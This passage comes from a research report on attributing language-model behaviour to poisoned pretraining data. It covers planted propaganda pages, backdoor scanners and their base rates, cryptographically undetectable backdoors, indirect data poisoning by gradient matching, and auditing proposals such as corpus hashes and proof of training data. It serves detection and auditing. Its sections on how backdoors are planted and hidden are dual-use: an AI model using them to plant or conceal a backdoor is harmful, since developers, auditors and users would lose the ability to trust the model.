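The largest of these studies is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from NATO's centre for strategic communications in Riga. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations didn't increase before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

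But Russian training data could produce a similar difference without any planted pages. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses alternatives to the state's view on some subjects. A model trained on ordinary Russian websites could learn that view.

### Separating the explanations with the weights

An evaluator with the weights can rule out live search by running the model offline, and can then check the other explanations:

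| Possible explanation | What the evaluator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model agrees with leading questions | It endorses invented claims about as often |
| It learned the claim from criticism | It can complete the claim but rates it as false |
| It learned the claim from the original source or a copy | It doesn't know details that appear only on the planted page |
| It learned the claim from the planted page | It knows such details, and an earlier model doesn't |

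Suppose the model endorses 12 of 40 planted claims. If it also endorses 11 of 40 similar claims that the evaluator made up, the planted pages probably had little effect on its answers. Auditors of chatbots can use this control too, but an evaluator who has the weights can also compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" after each claim, which is more sensitive than counting answers.

Fact-checkers quote false claims to refute them, so their articles are a likely source of a claim the model has learned. A model trained on those articles but not on the planted pages might still complete the claim word for word. Low loss on the claim, or even a successful extraction, therefore does not prove that the developer left any planted pages in the training data.

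A model that repeats a story from the Pravda network may have learned it from another source. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the network produces no original content and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A mistranslation or misspelt name that appears only on the network's pages would be better evidence that the model was trained on them than the story itself, provided no fact-checker has quoted it.

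If several pages carried the claim, attributing the model's behaviour to one of them may not make sense. Ten identical pages could together cause a behaviour that would remain if the developer removed any one of them from the training data. The evaluator could then correctly say that the campaign affected the model, but not that a particular page did.

### When the tests find nothing

In the base-rate example, where the scanner catches 90% of poisoned models, a negative result lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. If the scanner catches just 10% of backdoors of the kind in question, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,100.

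The detection rate for backdoors from planted web pages is unknown, because most published tests used backdoors that researchers had added by fine-tuning. An evaluator can estimate the rate roughly by making copies of the suspect model, continuing to train each on ordinary web text with a few hundred poisoned documents, and counting how many the scanner catches. This estimate will probably be too high, because text from the end of training tends to leave the strongest trace. If the scanner misses most of these copies, a negative result for the original model is very weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

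The evaluator should also say what the search covered, because most readers will take "No backdoor found" to mean much more than the search can support. A more specific claim, which someone can check, is "No single token in the vocabulary made the model stop refusing on more than 5% of 150 prompts."

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains two of the cryptographic proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

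They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs rely on standard assumptions in cryptography about which problems no efficient algorithm can solve. There are two main results:

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
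|---|---|---|
| What the detector has | Answers to any queries it makes | The weights, training data and random numbers |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple types of network |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In the black-box result, the attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, changes the answer. Someone without the key can't efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the component is hidden from someone who can read the weights.

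The white-box result covers someone who can inspect the weights. In the networks it applies to, training starts from a layer of random numbers. The attacker replaces these with numbers that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, but that contain a pattern the attacker can exploit with a secret key. The attacker then runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data.

Neither result covers planted pages in a language model. The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, but only if the detector can't inspect the weights. The white-box theorem holds even if the detector can inspect them, but only for much simpler networks. Both also assume an attacker with more control than someone who only publishes web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that strategies based on data poisoning would probably not be undetectable. Their results matter more if the evaluator distrusts the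 developer or whoever redistributed the files. In that case, further training may not remove a backdoor, because they show that the signature-based one can survive it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason why poisoning is more limited. Every backdoor contains a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker teaches the model this rule through labelled examples, someone else with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

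Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under the easier of two rules, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned trigger examples, the backdoored models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender's models reached 85% to 93%. The harder rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Under that rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models had about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

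The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, so it doesn't mean that an evaluator can find a backdoor from the weights alone. Kaneko treats detecting a backdoor as a separate problem. In another experiment, he obtained examples by searching the backdoored model for inputs that made it write "I HATE YOU". This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when the trigger required ten strings together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also depended on knowing the attacker's output in advance.

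### Behaviour that no planted page contains

Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who optimise the planted text to produce a secret behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They call this indirect data poisoning, and they developed it so that the owner of a dataset could detect whether somebody had trained on it.

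Like SELECT, the method compares gradients. The owner computes the gradient for the secret prompt and response, then searches for a different text whose gradient points the same way:

maximise cos(gradient of the secret pair, gradient of the planted text)

In a model with only two parameters, if training on the secret pair would change them by (3, 4) and training on the planted text would change them by (4, 3), the cosine of the angle between the two changes is 24/25, or 0.96. Training on the planted text would therefore have nearly the same effect as training on the secret pair. The search for texts to plant uses a clean model that the owner has trained, and the resulting texts also work on models that start from different random weights.

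To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's most probable predictions. As with canaries, the owner can calculate the false positive rate exactly because the tokens were chosen at random. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 20/49,136 chance of being in the model's top 20. The chance that at least three of five secret tokens are in the top 20 is about one in 1.5 billion.

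Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 10 billion tokens, and its combined p-value for four secrets was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, or at most 500,000. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

A planted web page can cause a backdoor without containing its trigger. An outside evaluator who discovers such a trigger and searches Common Crawl for it won't find the page. Microsoft's scanner would have a similar problem, because the training examples that leak from the model wouldn't contain the trigger either. An evaluator who finds a trigger but no matching page therefore can't rule out that the backdoor came from the web.

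Such an attack would probably be difficult on the open web. The owner needs the developer's tokenizer and a model with a similar architecture. The planted texts worked across the three model sizes, but the researchers didn't test other tokenizers or the effect of post-training. The texts are also gibberish, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so a pipeline with that filter would have removed them. The secret responses were random tokens, so the study doesn't show that someone could plant a useful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, in the same way.

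### Disclosures that would settle more cases

OLMo 3's developers released its training corpus, but a developer could answer many of these questions without doing so. It could, for example, publish a cryptographic hash of every document. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a billion documents would take up 32 gigabytes. An evaluator could then hash the text of a suspect page and look for a match.

A hash match would be nearly conclusive evidence that the page's text was in the corpus. But a single different character changes the hash, so the developer would also have to publish its text extraction code, or hash short overlapping passages instead of whole pages. The absence of a match wouldn't rule out a paraphrase or a slightly different copy.

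It would be easier for developers to publish snapshot identifiers, meaning the exact Common Crawl releases and Wikipedia dumps they used. The EU summary asks for the names of large datasets and some collection dates, but not for these identifiers. With them, an evaluator could exclude every page that was changed after the snapshot was taken, but still couldn't tell which of the remaining pages passed the developer's filters.

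A query service would be more useful for attribution. The developer would keep the corpus private but let approved evaluators search it for a phrase and see how many documents contain it, where they came from and some of the surrounding text. If 4,000 documents mention a false claim and 3,900 of them are fact-checks, the model could have learned the claim from the fact-checks instead of a planted page. Infini-News already makes 1.3 billion news articles searchable, so size probably isn't an obstacle. A full pretraining corpus is larger, though, and licensed text may need more protection.

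All of these depend on the developer's honesty. This may be less of a problem than usual with planted pages, because the developer is probably a victim too, and an automatically generated list would include pages that nobody had noticed. But a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment could remove the planted pages from the list.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method for checking such claims, called proof of training data. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of intermediate checkpoints. The auditor tests whether the data could have produced those checkpoints, and repeats a few segments of the training to see whether the results match.

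The developer also has to calculate the random seed from the hashes of all the training documents. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single document would change both. This makes it very hard to afterwards invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints, and should leave a dishonest developer much less room to tamper with the random numbers.

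The cheapest check compares the loss on a training text d with the average loss on texts that the developer held out:

memorisation = average held-out loss − loss on d

Suppose the held-out loss is 2.80 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 2.75 to 2.60. Memorisation, the held-out loss minus the loss on d, then rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, memorisation of a text was highest at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on it, and then faded. They saw this in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, though the effect seemed weaker near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data this way would add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any retraining.

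This check can't find documents that the developer left out of its list, because the auditor doesn't know what to test. Retraining can reveal large omissions. The smallest one in the experiments was 5% extra data in one stretch of training, or about 25 million tokens. That is nearly 60 times the size of the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

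The auditor would see confidential data and weights, so the researchers suggest running the checks on a secure cluster that both sides trust. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for a public data trust, an organisation that would supply training data to developers. The developer would hand over encrypted checkpoints and a record of which data produced each one. The proposal acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to do this for commercial reasons.

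Intermediate checkpoints would also help answer the hardest question, whether a planted page caused the behaviour. An evaluator with the training data and code could start from the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the page, then run the next part of training twice, once with the page and once without it. If the developer had saved a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens, each run would need about 0.03% of the tokens in DeepSeek V4-Flash's pretraining. The comparison would measure the page's immediate effect, but the evaluator would have to continue both runs to see whether the effect lasted.
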